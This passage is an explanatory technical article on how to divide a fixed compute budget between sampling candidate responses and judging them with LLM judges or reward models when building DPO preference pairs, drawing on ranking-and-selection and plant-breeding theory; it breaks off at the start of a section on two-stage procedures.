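# Dividing compute between generating and judging candidate responses in preference data

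## What is the budget spent on, and what should it buy?

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. After a language model has learned to predict text and imitate worked examples, developers train it on these records to make helpful, correct and safe responses more likely. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now automate the work. A model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge assesses them, and a program keeps one as preferred and one as rejected. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that more than 98% of the model's alignment data was synthetic.

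Generating and judging responses both use compute, and the judge makes mistakes. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between generating more responses and judging fewer responses more carefully. Neither extreme works, because a single response can't form a pair however many times it is judged, and judging a hundred responses by coin toss gives a random pair. The right split depends on how much compute each response and each judgment takes, how the judge errs, and what the developer wants from the pair.

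### One prompt through the pipeline

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a typical pipeline. For each prompt, the partly trained model writes four candidate responses, sampled at random so that they differ. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gives each candidate a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest scorer becomes the chosen response and the lowest the rejected one, with ties broken at random. A filter then keeps the pair only if the top score is above 6, the gap between the two scores is at least 2, and the longer response is at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 154,561 pairs, including a small safety set scored on its own scale. If *n* is the number of candidates per prompt and *m* is the number of judgments per candidate, this pipeline has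 *n* = 4 and *m* = 1.

Training on the pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO). It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, while a frozen copy of the model from before this stage acts as an anchor. For a prompt *x* with chosen response *y_w* and rejected response *y_l*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, give the loss in a form equivalent to

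$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the frozen copy, σ the logistic function and β a constant that sets the strength of the anchor. The judge's scores appear nowhere in it. A pair with a gap of seven points counts the same as a pair with a gap of two, and a pair with its label the wrong way round pushes the model the wrong way.

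The judge in the middle step can be an exact checker, a reward model, a prompted language model or a person. Most prompts have no exact checker, but NVIDIA was able to compare answers to maths problems with known solutions and use small programs to verify instructions about format. A reward model is a language model whose last layer returns numbers instead of words. In NVIDIA's version, that layer produces five ratings, including helpfulness and correctness, and a weighted sum combines them into one score. A prompted language-model judge is an ordinary chat model instructed to grade one response or compare two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a standard prompt, which asks for a short explanation and then a verdict.

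### What a judgment costs

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a cost formula that fits this pipeline, although they wrote it for models that solve maths and science problems. In units of one generated candidate, the cost of a prompt is

$$C = n(1 + \lambda m)$$

where λ is the cost of one judgment relative to one generation. It follows from a rule of thumb that a model with *P* parameters performs about 2*P* arithmetic operations per token it writes. If the generator has *P_G* parameters and writes *T_G* tokens per candidate, and the judge has *P_J* parameters and writes *T_J* tokens per judgment, then λ = *P_J T_J* / *P_G T_G*. Singhi and colleagues used equally large models for both jobs, so their λ is a plain ratio of token counts. They allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a verdict from a fine-tuned verifier, which makes λ = 2.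 For a prompted 70-billion-parameter judge with the same limit on solutions and verdicts, λ = 1.

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter generator writes 500 tokens in reply to a 100-token prompt. A reward model writes nothing, so the formula taken literally gives λ = 0, even though reading takes some compute. If tokens read count the same as tokens written, a reward model of 0.4 billion parameters that reads all 600 tokens has λ = (0.4 × 600) / (8 × 500) = 0.06. A reward model of 8 billion parameters has λ = 1.2 on the same arithmetic, but this overstates the hardware time it needs in practice, because hardware can process a finished text in parallel, much faster than it could write it. A judge as large as the generator that reasons for 2,000 tokens before its verdict has λ = 4, before counting anything it reads.

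*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measured times, which are better than calculated ones. A 7-billion-parameter model took 6.4 GPU-hours to write 54,236 candidates, four for each prompt. An 8-billion-parameter judge, with its reasoning mode off, then assessed every candidate four times: once each for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and once as a critic looking for flaws. That took 6.8 GPU-hours, so λ*m* was about 1.06 and λ about 0.27. Nearly all the compute went on generating and judging, the two items in the formula. Training took only 0.6 of the 13.8 GPU-hours, an unusually small share because a strict filter kept just 1,871 candidates.

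Elaborate judging can use far more compute than generation. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares ways of scoring groups of responses during reinforcement learning. Scoring each response in a group once takes 8 calls of about 1,070 tokens. Comparing every pair of responses on each criterion separately takes 112 calls of about 2,320 tokens, or about thirty times as many tokens per group. *m* also does not reflect how pairwise comparison grows with the number of candidates. Comparing all pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, so each new candidate adds more comparisons than the last.

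How many candidates and judgments a budget covers depends heavily on λ, the compute needed for one judgment relative to one generation. At λ = 0.05, the compute for twelve generations covers ten candidates judged four times each. At λ = 1, it covers six candidates judged once each, four judged twice, three judged three times or two judged five times. At λ = 4, it covers two candidates judged once each, with enough left over for two more generations.

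### Settings in use

Published pipelines mostly sample four or five candidates. Xiao and colleagues say five is enough for significant gains in practice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, also use five, which they say balances diversity against the compute needed for sampling. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a pair of Cantonese reasoning models, samples four. At the large end, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) samples 32 for models that handle images. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter model grade its own responses out of five, with a justification of up to 100 words. Because the grades varied between runs, they sampled three for each candidate and averaged them.

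| Pipeline | Candidates per prompt | Judging of each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 4 | Three grades from the generating model, averaged |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | An overall score from GPT-4o, with web search and a reward model as aids |
| Yao and colleagues | 4 | Three scores on different criteria, plus a critic |
| *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* | 32 | Scores against criteria written for the prompt |
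| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 4 | Scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash on several dimensions, combined with language and length |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 4 | One score from gpt-oss-120b |

Some preference pairs can be built without a judge. For part of the data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3 used 125,000 such pairs and another 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser among responses from a pool of 23 models. In the cost formula, the unjudged half has *n* = 2 and *m* = 0.

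### Ways to judge more carefully

The simplest way to spend more compute on judging is to repeat the judgment and average the results or take a majority vote. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models each judge the same 29 pairs fifty times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and it took eleven repeats for a majority vote to match the fifty-vote verdict with 95% probability. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so these figures are nearer to a worst case than to an ordinary one. They also measure only agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

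Another option is a longer judgment. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) distinguishes sampling several outputs in parallel from extending a single line of reasoning, and both use more compute. Judges that write out criteria and apply them at length add substantially to inference compute, so *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) aims to compress the reasoning. A developer can also use a stronger judge, or give the judge tools such as the web search in Anyprefer. Human judges are the last resort, but many projects cannot afford them; *CantoneseLLM v2* used no human labels for lack of resources.

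Using more compute to judge responses does not guarantee a better judgment. NVIDIA first judged each pair by prompting a language model twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and kept only consistent verdicts. It later switched to its reward model, which scores responses without generating text. On a benchmark category of pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model scored 0.87 and the prompted judge 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5.

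### Random and systematic error

Averaging repeated scores reduces a judge's random error but not its bias. For example, a judge might compare a padded response truly worth 6 on a ten-point scale with a terse one truly worth 7. It adds 1.5 points to the padded response for its length, and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge scores each response once, the worse one gets the higher score 64% of the time. This rises to 87% when ten scores per response are averaged, and to 99% with fifty. Without the length bonus, averaging ten scores would put the better response ahead 99% of the time.

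The run-to-run variation is random judge error, and averaging shrinks it. The bonus for length is systematic judge error: it recurs whenever this judge sees this response, so more judgments only make the judge more reliably wrong. Write σ_q for the spread of true quality among the candidates for one prompt, σ_b for the spread of the systematic errors and σ_e for that of the random errors. If the three are independent, the correlation between the averaged score and true quality is

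$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}}$$

This correlation is the judge's reliability. Raising *m* removes only the last term, so reliability has a ceiling below 1 whenever σ_b is above zero. A reward model is the limiting case because it gives a response the same score every time. All its error is systematic, so a second judgment from it adds no information.

Prompted judges have a lot of both systematic bias and random noise. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which separates the two, lists well-documented preferences for a response's position, for length and for the judge's own writing. For a German public-sector benchmark, *MÖVE* (2026) found that scores varied two to four times as much across three judges as across ten runs of one judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, found judges that were consistent but wrong, each in its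 own direction. In the same audit, the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the judge's output, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores more repeatable but doesn't correct their bias.

### What a good pair is

"The best use of the budget" can mean at least four things. Suppose five candidates have true qualities of 9.0, 8.9, 6, 5 and 2, and the judge's scores have no bias but have random error with a standard deviation of 1.

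A developer who wants the best possible chosen response has to tell the 9.0 from the 8.9. Ranking those two correctly 95% of the time takes about 540 judgments of each. Whether that is worth the compute depends on how the developer measures failure. If the measure is the probability of correct selection, the chance that the pick is the best in the pool, then choosing the 8.9 counts as a failure. Another measure is opportunity cost, the quality of the best candidate minus that of the one picked, which is only 0.1 when the developer picks the 8.9. A developer who cares about opportunity cost should stop judging early and perhaps sample another candidate, in the hope of getting a 10.

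A developer who wants the largest true gap between the chosen and rejected responses has to spend compute on identifying both the best and the worst candidates, because a mistake about the worst shrinks the gap as much as an equal mistake about the best. A correct label requires only that the chosen response be truly better than the rejected one. Judging the 9.0 and the 2 candidates once each is almost enough to establish this, so the rest of the budget can go to another prompt.

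The developer ultimately cares about the trained model, but cannot calculate from the pool of responses which pair will improve it most. The other goals are imperfect proxies for this one. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the highest and lowest scorers from ever larger pools did not steadily improve the trained models, and sometimes made them worse.

Two older fields study the choice of the best option from noisy measurements. Ranking and selection grew up in simulation research, where an engineer might compare factory layouts by running a random simulation of each. Best-arm identification belongs to the theory of bandits, named after slot machines, and asks which machine pays best on average when the pulls made in finding out earn nothing. The terms translate directly:

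| Preference data | Ranking and selection | Best-arm identification |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Alternative | Arm |
| Judgment | Replication | Pull |
| Opportunity cost | Opportunity cost | Simple regret |

The assumptions of the standard problems fit preference data less well. In those problems, the alternatives exist from the start, adding one to the pool uses none of the budget, and enough measurements of any one will reveal its true value. In preference data, generating a candidate response uses part of the budget before anyone can judge it, and no number of scores from a biased judge will reveal the response's true value.

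## How many candidates and how many judgments, if every candidate is treated alike?

The simplest way to divide a compute budget for one prompt is to give each of *n* candidates the same number of judgments, *m*, and keep the one with the highest average score. Increasing *n* improves the best candidate in the pool, while increasing *m* makes it more likely that the pick is that candidate or one close to it in quality. If quality and judge error both follow normal distributions, one short formula covers both effects.

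### The gain from picking the top scorer

As before, σ_q is the spread of true quality among the candidates for a prompt, and σ_e is the spread of the random error in a single judgment. We ignore systematic error for now.

The average of *m* judgments then varies among candidates with a standard deviation of √(σ_q² + σ_e²/*m*). Part of a high average is quality and part is luck. If a candidate's average is *s* points above the mean, its true quality is on average only ρ²*s* above the mean, where ρ(*m*) = σ_q/√(σ_q² + σ_e²/*m*) is the judge's reliability without the bias term. Now write *e*(*n*) for the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty. The highest of *n* average scores lies *e*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, so the expected true quality of the top scorer, measured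 from the average candidate, is

$$\text{gain} = \rho^2 \cdot \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}\cdot e(n) = \sigma_q\,\rho(m)\,e(n)$$

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Determining the Optimal Sampling Set Size for Random Search*, derive the formula this way for simulation studies. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove it again for AI agents that choose among candidate programs. They note that geneticists call it the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection is the selection intensity (here *e*(*n*)) times the accuracy (ρ) times the spread (σ_q).

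A normal distribution is symmetric, so on average the lowest scorer is as far below the average candidate as the highest is above it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) uses the same argument to show that the expected range of a sample is twice its expected maximum. The expected gap in true quality between the highest and lowest scorers is therefore 2σ_q ρ(*m*) *e*(*n*). The same *n* and *m* should therefore suit a developer who wants the best chosen response and one who wants the widest gap. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 2.06σ_q for four candidates and 3.74σ_q for twenty, based on the table in Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*. The best *n* and *m* can differ between the two goals if quality is lopsided, for example if most candidates are decent and a few are terrible.

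Few developers know σ_e, but many know how often their judge ranks a pair correctly. Lee and colleagues relate the two with a formula in which a judge with reliability ρ ranks two random candidates correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. With a single judgment per candidate, the judge ranks 75% of pairs correctly when σ_e = σ_q, 65% when σ_e = 2σ_q, and 85% when σ_e = σ_q/2.

### Does the formula fit language-model judges?

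A perfect judge would gain σ_q *e*(*n*), so the formula predicts that a real judge captures a share ρ of the improvement that perfect selection would give. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidates and a stored reference score for each. Five judges scored the candidates for a sample of 500 prompts:

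| Judge | Correlation with reference, within a prompt | Share of the ideal gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge's result is within about six percentage points of the prediction, which is good for a formula with no fitted parameters. But the formula needs the correlation among candidates for the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across the whole dataset but only 0.27 within prompts, and choosing by those scores captured 21% of the ideal gain. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had better answers in general, which doesn't help to choose between four answers to the same prompt.

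Landesberg attributes the shortfall from 27% to 21% mainly to ties. GPT-5 could answer with any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty of them, and it gave both candidates the same score in 67% of pairs. In a simulation with the noise held fixed, replacing a continuous scale with a five-level one reduced the share captured from 58% to 41%.

Coarse scores can make an extra judgment harmful, which can't happen in the normal model. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, give an example with two candidates of true quality 0 and 0.5 and a judge whose error is either +1 or −1. Choosing the candidate with the higher score finds the better one 75% of the time with one judgment per candidate, but only 69% of the time with the average of two.

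### Splitting sixty units of compute

Suppose the budget is 60 units, where one unit is the compute for one candidate, and a judgment also takes one unit (λ = 1). The budget then covers *n* = 60/(1 + *m*) candidates. The table gives the gain in units of σ_q for three levels of judge noise.

| Judgments each, *m* | Candidates, *n* | σ_e = ½σ_q | σ_e = σ_q | σ_e = 2σ_q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | **1.83** | 1.44 | 0.91 |
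| 2 | 20 | 1.76 | **1.52** | 1.08 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.58 | 1.46 | **1.15** |
| 5 | 10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 29 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With σ_e = σ_q, the best split is twenty candidates judged twice each. With σ_e = 2σ_q, it is twelve judged four times each. The optimum is flat in both cases. At the lower noise level, judging thirty candidates once loses 5% of the gain and judging twelve four times loses 4%. At the higher level, anything from two to nine judgments per candidate comes within 9% of the best, but judging thirty candidates once loses 21%, and judging two candidates 29 times loses more than half. A developer who guesses the noise wrong by a factor of two will lose a few per cent, so a precise estimate of σ_e isn't worth much compute.

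The best split satisfies a simple balance. Adding 1% to *m* raises ρ by (1 − ρ²)/2 per cent. Adding 1% to *n* raises *e*(*n*) by η per cent, where η is about 0.51 at five candidates, 0.33 at ten, 0.24 at twenty and 0.18 at forty. Extra candidates bring their own judgments with them, so they raise the whole bill, whereas extra judgments raise only the judging part. If *w* = λ*m*/(1 + λ*m*) is the share of the budget that goes on judging, the best split has

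$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{2} = w\,\eta(n)$$

apart from rounding to whole numbers. For twenty candidates judged twice with σ_e = σ_q, the left side is 0.167 and the right side 0.159. Since η falls as the pool grows, bigger budgets call for more reliable judging as well as more candidates.

Published pipelines are much smaller than this. LLM-jp-4 judges four candidates once each, which takes eight units at λ = 1. Judging two candidates three times each would also take eight units, but it is worse however noisy the judge is. Tripling the judgments raises ρ by a factor of at most √3, which raises the 0.56 for two candidates to at most 0.98, below the 1.03 for four. With twelve units, the best choice depends on the noise. Six candidates judged once are best if σ_e = σ_q, while four judged twice are about 5% better if σ_e = 2σ_q. For budgets this small, one judgment each is a reasonable default when a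 judgment takes about as much compute as a candidate.

### When judgments are cheaper or more expensive

The next table keeps the budget at 60 and varies λ. Each cell gives the best split in whole numbers and the gain in units of σ_q.

| λ | σ_e = σ_q | σ_e = 2σ_q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 candidates × 10 judgments, 2.06 | 30 × 20, 1.86 |
| 0.25 | 30 × 4, 1.83 | 20 × 8, 1.52 |
| 1 | 20 × 2, 1.52 | 12 × 4, 1.15 |
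| 4 | 12 × 1, 1.15 | 6 × 2, 0.73 |

When each judgment takes less compute, the same budget allows more candidates and more judgments of each. The second row is close to the λ that Yao and colleagues measured. The first row applies only to a judge that uses very little compute and whose scores vary between runs. Most judges with a λ near 0.05 are small reward models, which gain nothing from repeated judging.

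Some gains appear twice in the table because a judge's noise and its compute per judgment affect the gain only through the product λσ_e²/σ_q². A judge with twice the σ_e and a quarter of the λ gives the same gain from the same number of candidates if it judges each one four times as often. So a developer choosing between two judges can multiply each one's compute per judgment by its error variance and pick the judge with the smaller product. This works only if the error is random and the budget allows the more accurate judge to judge each candidate at least once.

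Generating more candidates does little to make up for an inaccurate judge, because *e*(*n*) grows no faster than √(2 ln *n*). Going from 8 candidates to 1,024 multiplies it by only 2.3. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge right on 61.5% of pairs needs 907 candidates to match the gain that a judge right on 79.4% gets from eight. They took the two accuracies from different test sets, so the comparison is only illustrative. If all the weaker judge's error were random, it could match that gain by judging the same eight candidates thirteen times each. This would take 8 candidates and 104 judgments, instead of 907 of each.

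### Field plots and simulation runs

Plant breeders with a fixed number of plots face the same choice, because they can plant many varieties once each or fewer varieties several times. Gauch and Zobel's *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments* (1996) gives tables of the number of replications that yields the best selected varieties. Gauch and Zobel also found that, even with the best number of replications, the value of an experiment rises only with the logarithm of the number of plots. Testing *n* varieties on *m* plots each has a cost roughly proportional to *nm*, since a new variety costs almost nothing beyond its plots. This corresponds to the formula *C* = *n*(1 + λ*m*) when λ is so large that the cost of generation is negligible.

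Da Silva Filho (2013), in *Optimizing the number of progenies and replications in plant breeding experiments*, considered a field of 600 plots. He measured reliability by heritability, the share of the variation between plots that is genetic, which equals ρ² for a single judgment. If the breeder wants to keep 30 lines, planting 300 lines twice is better at a heritability of 0.35, while planting 600 lines once is better at 0.5, where σ_e = σ_q. The choice also depends on how many lines the breeder keeps. In his simulations with a heritability of 0.5, planting twice was better for keeping 10 lines and planting once was better for keeping 34. When the number of lines kept exceeds 18.5% of the number of plots, a single planting is best at any heritability.

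That threshold helps to explain why single judgments work better for small pools. A pipeline that keeps one response as chosen for every four judgments isn't very selective, so more precise judgments don't help it much. At one response for every sixty judgments, selection is much stricter, and repeated judging starts to be worth the compute.

Simulation researchers studied this problem later. Lee and Chew (2003), in *A Simulation Study on Sampling and Selecting Under Fixed Computing Budget*, divided 10,000 runs equally among a varying number of alternatives. With normally distributed quality and σ_e = σ_q, the best of the six splits they tried was 2,000 alternatives with five runs each, for a gain of 3.17σ_q. With noise five times as large, the best was 100 alternatives with 100 runs each, for a gain of 2.23σ_q. When the noise was high, they found it best to give each alternative enough runs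 to reduce the noise in its average to about half of σ_q, and to use the remaining runs for more alternatives. They remark that this is still a lot of noise by traditional standards.

In the 60-unit example, the best splits leave the averaged noise at 0.7σ_q and 1.0σ_q, so half of σ_q is not a universal target. The difference follows from the balance condition, because adding another candidate to a pool of 2,000 helps so little that more reliable judging is a better use of compute.

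Lee and Chew also found that the best split depends on the shapes of the distributions. They first tried errors that were bounded in the favourable direction and often fell near that bound. With uniform noise five times the spread of quality, running 10,000 alternatives once each gained 3.03σ_q, while running 100 alternatives 100 times each gained 2.24σ_q. Having more alternatives helps in this case because a good one whose error is close to the bound can't lose to a much worse one. When a few errors were very large and favourable, the 10,000 alternatives gained only 0.20σ_q, against 2.22σ_q for the smaller set. A judge that occasionally gives top marks to a terrible response makes errors of this kind, so it calls for fewer candidates and more judgments of each than the normal model suggests. A ceiling on true quality also favours fewer candidates, because it limits how much better the best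 of a larger sample can be.

Zhu and colleagues turned the normal model into a formula for the number of alternatives. They approximated *e*(*n*) by *an*(*n* + *b*)^(−*c*), with *a* = 1.594, *b* = 3.671 and *c* = 0.8951, which fits closely between 3 and 1,000. For a total of *T* judgments and *R* = σ_e²/(*T*σ_q²), setting the derivative of the gain to zero gives

$$n^* = \frac{2(1-c) + bR + \sqrt{\left(2(1-c)+bR\right)^2 + 8b(2c-1)R}}{2(2c-1)R}$$

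With 60 judgments and σ_e = σ_q, the formula gives 36 candidates with about 1.7 judgments each. This is more than the twenty candidates in the earlier table because the formula leaves out the compute used to generate them.

In eighteen simulated scenarios, the formula came within 0.6% of the best result that Zhu and colleagues could find by trying every size. They found that a cruder rule, using √*T* alternatives, did well when noise was high but lost up to 36% when it was low. Another, running each alternative once, was best in the least noisy scenarios but lost 72% in the noisiest. The formula requires σ_q and σ_e, which a user would have to estimate along the way. A journal version, *Balancing Search and Estimation in Random Search Based Stochastic Simulation Optimization* (2016), builds a practical method on the formula and reports significant improvements on common benchmark problems.

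### How the split changes as the budget grows

In the normal model there is always a better candidate to find, so the best *m* grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *n*, and nearly all of a larger budget goes into a larger pool. Real quality often has a ceiling, since a response can't be better than complete, correct and clear. In *Limit Theorems for Simulation-based Optimization via Random Search*, Chia and Glynn (2013) study a problem with a ceiling, which is to find the highest point of a smooth function in *d* dimensions from noisy measurements. They pick *n* points at random, measure each *m* times and choose the one with the highest average.

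Glynn (2011), in *Limit Theorems for Random Search*, gives a short balancing argument for the best split of a budget *c* = *nm*:

1. Averaging *m* measurements leaves an error of about *m*^(−1/2).
2. The nearest of *n* random points lies at a distance of about *n*^(−1/*d*) from the peak. A smooth function is flat at its peak, so the loss in value grows as the square of the distance and is about *n*^(−2/*d*).
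3. If one of these errors is much larger than the other, moving budget towards it lowers the total. So at the best split they shrink together, with *m*^(−1/2) ≈ *n*^(−2/*d*).

Substituting *c* = *nm* gives

$$n \propto c^{d/(d+4)}, \qquad m \propto c^{4/(d+4)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto c^{-2/(d+4)}$$

Chia and Glynn prove that the error shrinks at this rate and derive its limiting distribution. Without noise, *m* = 1 would be enough and the error would fall as *c*^(−2/*d*).

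Responses to a prompt have no natural *d*. But the dimension matters in the argument only because it sets how rare near-best points are. The points within ε of the peak value lie within a distance of about √ε, so a random point is one of them with a probability proportional to ε^(*d*/2). The argument therefore carries over to any pool in which the chance that a candidate comes within ε of the best possible quality is proportional to ε^β, with β = *d*/2:

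$$n \propto c^{\beta/(\beta+2)}, \qquad m \propto c^{2/(\beta+2)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto c^{-1/(\beta+2)}$$

| β | Candidates grow as | Judgments of each grow as | Budget needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c*^0.33 | *c*^0.67 | 8 times |
| 2 | *c*^0.5 | *c*^0.5 | 16 times |
| 4 | *c*^0.67 | *c*^0.33 | 64 times |
| 8 | *c*^0.8 | *c*^0.2 | 1,024 times |

When near-best responses are common, β is small and extra budget should go mainly to judging. If a substantial fraction of the candidates are correct, as with easy arithmetic, β is 0 and nearly all of the extra budget should go to judging. When near-best responses are rare, most of it should go to sampling. The compute needed to generate each candidate doesn't affect these exponents, because 1 + λ*m* is close to λ*m* once *m* is large. Nobody can determine β from a prompt, so the exponents for language models have to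 come from experiments.

The rates also describe large budgets, which preference pipelines don't have. Du and Hong (2026), in *Understanding the Variance Dichotomy in Continuous Simulation Optimization*, prove that the best achievable error is limited by the larger of two terms, one that depends on the noise and one that doesn't. When the budget is small and the noise is low, the second term is larger, and the search is about as hard as it would be without noise. The slower rates set in as the budget grows, and sooner if the noise is high. Du and Hong use this to explain a long-standing puzzle in their field, why adding careful ranking-and-selection steps to a search has generally not improved its results much. For a pool of four or five responses and a fairly precise judge, their result suggests putting more of the compute into generating candidates.

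All these rates assume that every candidate gets the same number of judgments, and Chia and Glynn offer them as a baseline for more sophisticated methods. Glynn reports that dropping a candidate as soon as it is clearly not the best gets arbitrarily close to the noise-free rate.

### The winner's score is too high

A developer may also want to know how good the chosen response is, and its own average score is a biased answer. The winner is partly the candidate with the luckiest errors. In the normal model its score overstates its quality by

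$$(1-\rho^2)\,\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2/m}\;\,e(n)$$

on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this for systems that repeatedly keep the best-measured of several changes to themselves, and identifies it with what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reaches an equivalent formula for leaderboards scored by a panel of judges.

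When σ_e = σ_q, the winner among thirty candidates judged once each scores 2.89σ_q above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.44σ_q above the mean, so half of its apparent lead comes from judging error. The winner among twenty candidates judged twice each has a lower average score, 2.29σ_q above the mean, but a higher true quality, 1.52σ_q above the mean. When σ_e = 2σ_q, the winner among thirty candidates judged once each scores 4.57σ_q above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.91σ_q above the mean.

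Glynn's condition for the top score in a large pool to approach the true best value is that log(*n*)/*m* must go to zero, because the largest of *n* averaged errors is about σ_e√(2 ln *n*/*m*). If *m* grows more slowly than log(*n*), the top score comes to reflect the most extreme error the judge can make instead of the quality of any candidate. If the two grow in proportion, the top score settles on a wrong value. Errors with heavy tails require many more judgments. Ensor and Glynn (1997) had already studied how fast replications must grow when the points form a grid, in *Stochastic Optimization via Grid Search*. The even-split rates of Chia and Glynn meet the condition easily, since *m* grows as a power of *n*.

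The same ratio matters with ordinary numbers of candidates. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which studies improving the software around an AI agent by trial and selection, bounds the inflation by σ_e√(2 ln *n*/*m*). With 10 to 30 candidates and one run each, the bound was 0.05 to 0.06, above the study's threshold of 0.035. With four runs each, it fell to between 0.025 and 0.03, below the threshold.

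Inflation affects filters such as LLM-jp-4's minimum gap of two points, but not which candidate wins. The expected gap in quality is ρ² times the gap in scores, so if ρ² is one half, a two-point gap in scores means a one-point gap in quality on average. A developer who knows ρ² can compensate by raising the threshold.

Another remedy is to judge the winner once more and use only the new score. Shah and Li show that this gives an unbiased estimate of the average score the judge would give the winner. They also prove that if the selection used all the original scores, no calculation on those scores can give an unbiased estimate for every possible judge. For a preference pair, this takes two extra judgments, one for each response, so a pipeline that judges four candidates once each would need six judgments instead of four.

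## How do ranking-and-selection procedures divide judgments within a fixed pool?

Splitting judgments evenly among candidates is wasteful, because once a few scores have shown that a candidate is poor, scoring it again does little to show which candidate is best. Ranking and selection has two main ways to divide judgments better within a fixed pool. Indifference-zone procedures start from a required accuracy and calculate how many judgments are needed to reach it. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) starts from a fixed number of judgments and divides them to maximize the chance of picking the best candidate.

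Both procedures apply only to judges whose scores vary between runs. They are designed to find the candidate with the highest long-run average score, so neither corrects a judge's systematic error.

### A guarantee with a margin

No fixed number of judgments is always enough to find the best candidate, because the top two may differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed a compromise, which *Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) explains with proofs. The user names the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and is indifferent between candidates closer than that. The procedure must pick the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α whenever that candidate leads the second best by δ or more.

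Suppose the judge's random error has a known standard deviation σ, the same for every candidate. With two candidates judged *n* times each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). A true lead of δ survives this noise with 95% probability if it is at least *z* = 1.645 of those standard deviations, which gives

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 z^2}{\delta^2}$$

For δ = σ this is 5.4, so each candidate needs 6 judgments. For δ = 0.5σ it is 21.6, so each needs 22. With more candidates the best one has to beat several rivals at once, and a larger constant *h* replaces *z*:

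| Candidates | Judgments of each, δ = σ | Judgments of each, δ = 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 4 | 9 | 35 |
| 10 | 12 | 47 |

These numbers are set for the worst case, in which every rival trails the best by exactly δ. Real pools are more spread out, so the procedure usually exceeds its guarantee and uses more judgments than necessary. Chau, Fu and colleagues (2014) note in *Simulation Optimization* that an earlier large comparison of procedures found the same tendency.

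A second form of the guarantee suits preference data better. Kim and Nelson show that Bechhofer's procedure picks a candidate within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α, however close the candidates are. Simulation researchers call this good selection.

On a judge's scale, δ should be a difference too small to matter for training. One way to set it is to use a minimum score gap, such as LLM-jp-4's two points, and treat smaller differences as unimportant. With δ = 2 and σ = 1, three judgments of each of four candidates are enough. A developer without such a filter could have people compare responses at various score gaps and set δ at the gap where they begin to agree on which is better. It also helps to convert δ into the accuracy of single judgments. A judge that scores each of two candidates once ranks them correctly 76% of the time if they differ by σ, and 64% if they differ by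 0.5σ.

### When the noise is unknown

In practice σ is unknown, and Kim and Nelson point out that no single round of judging can then give the guarantee. The simplest remedy is a two-stage procedure that Yosef Rinott published in 1978:

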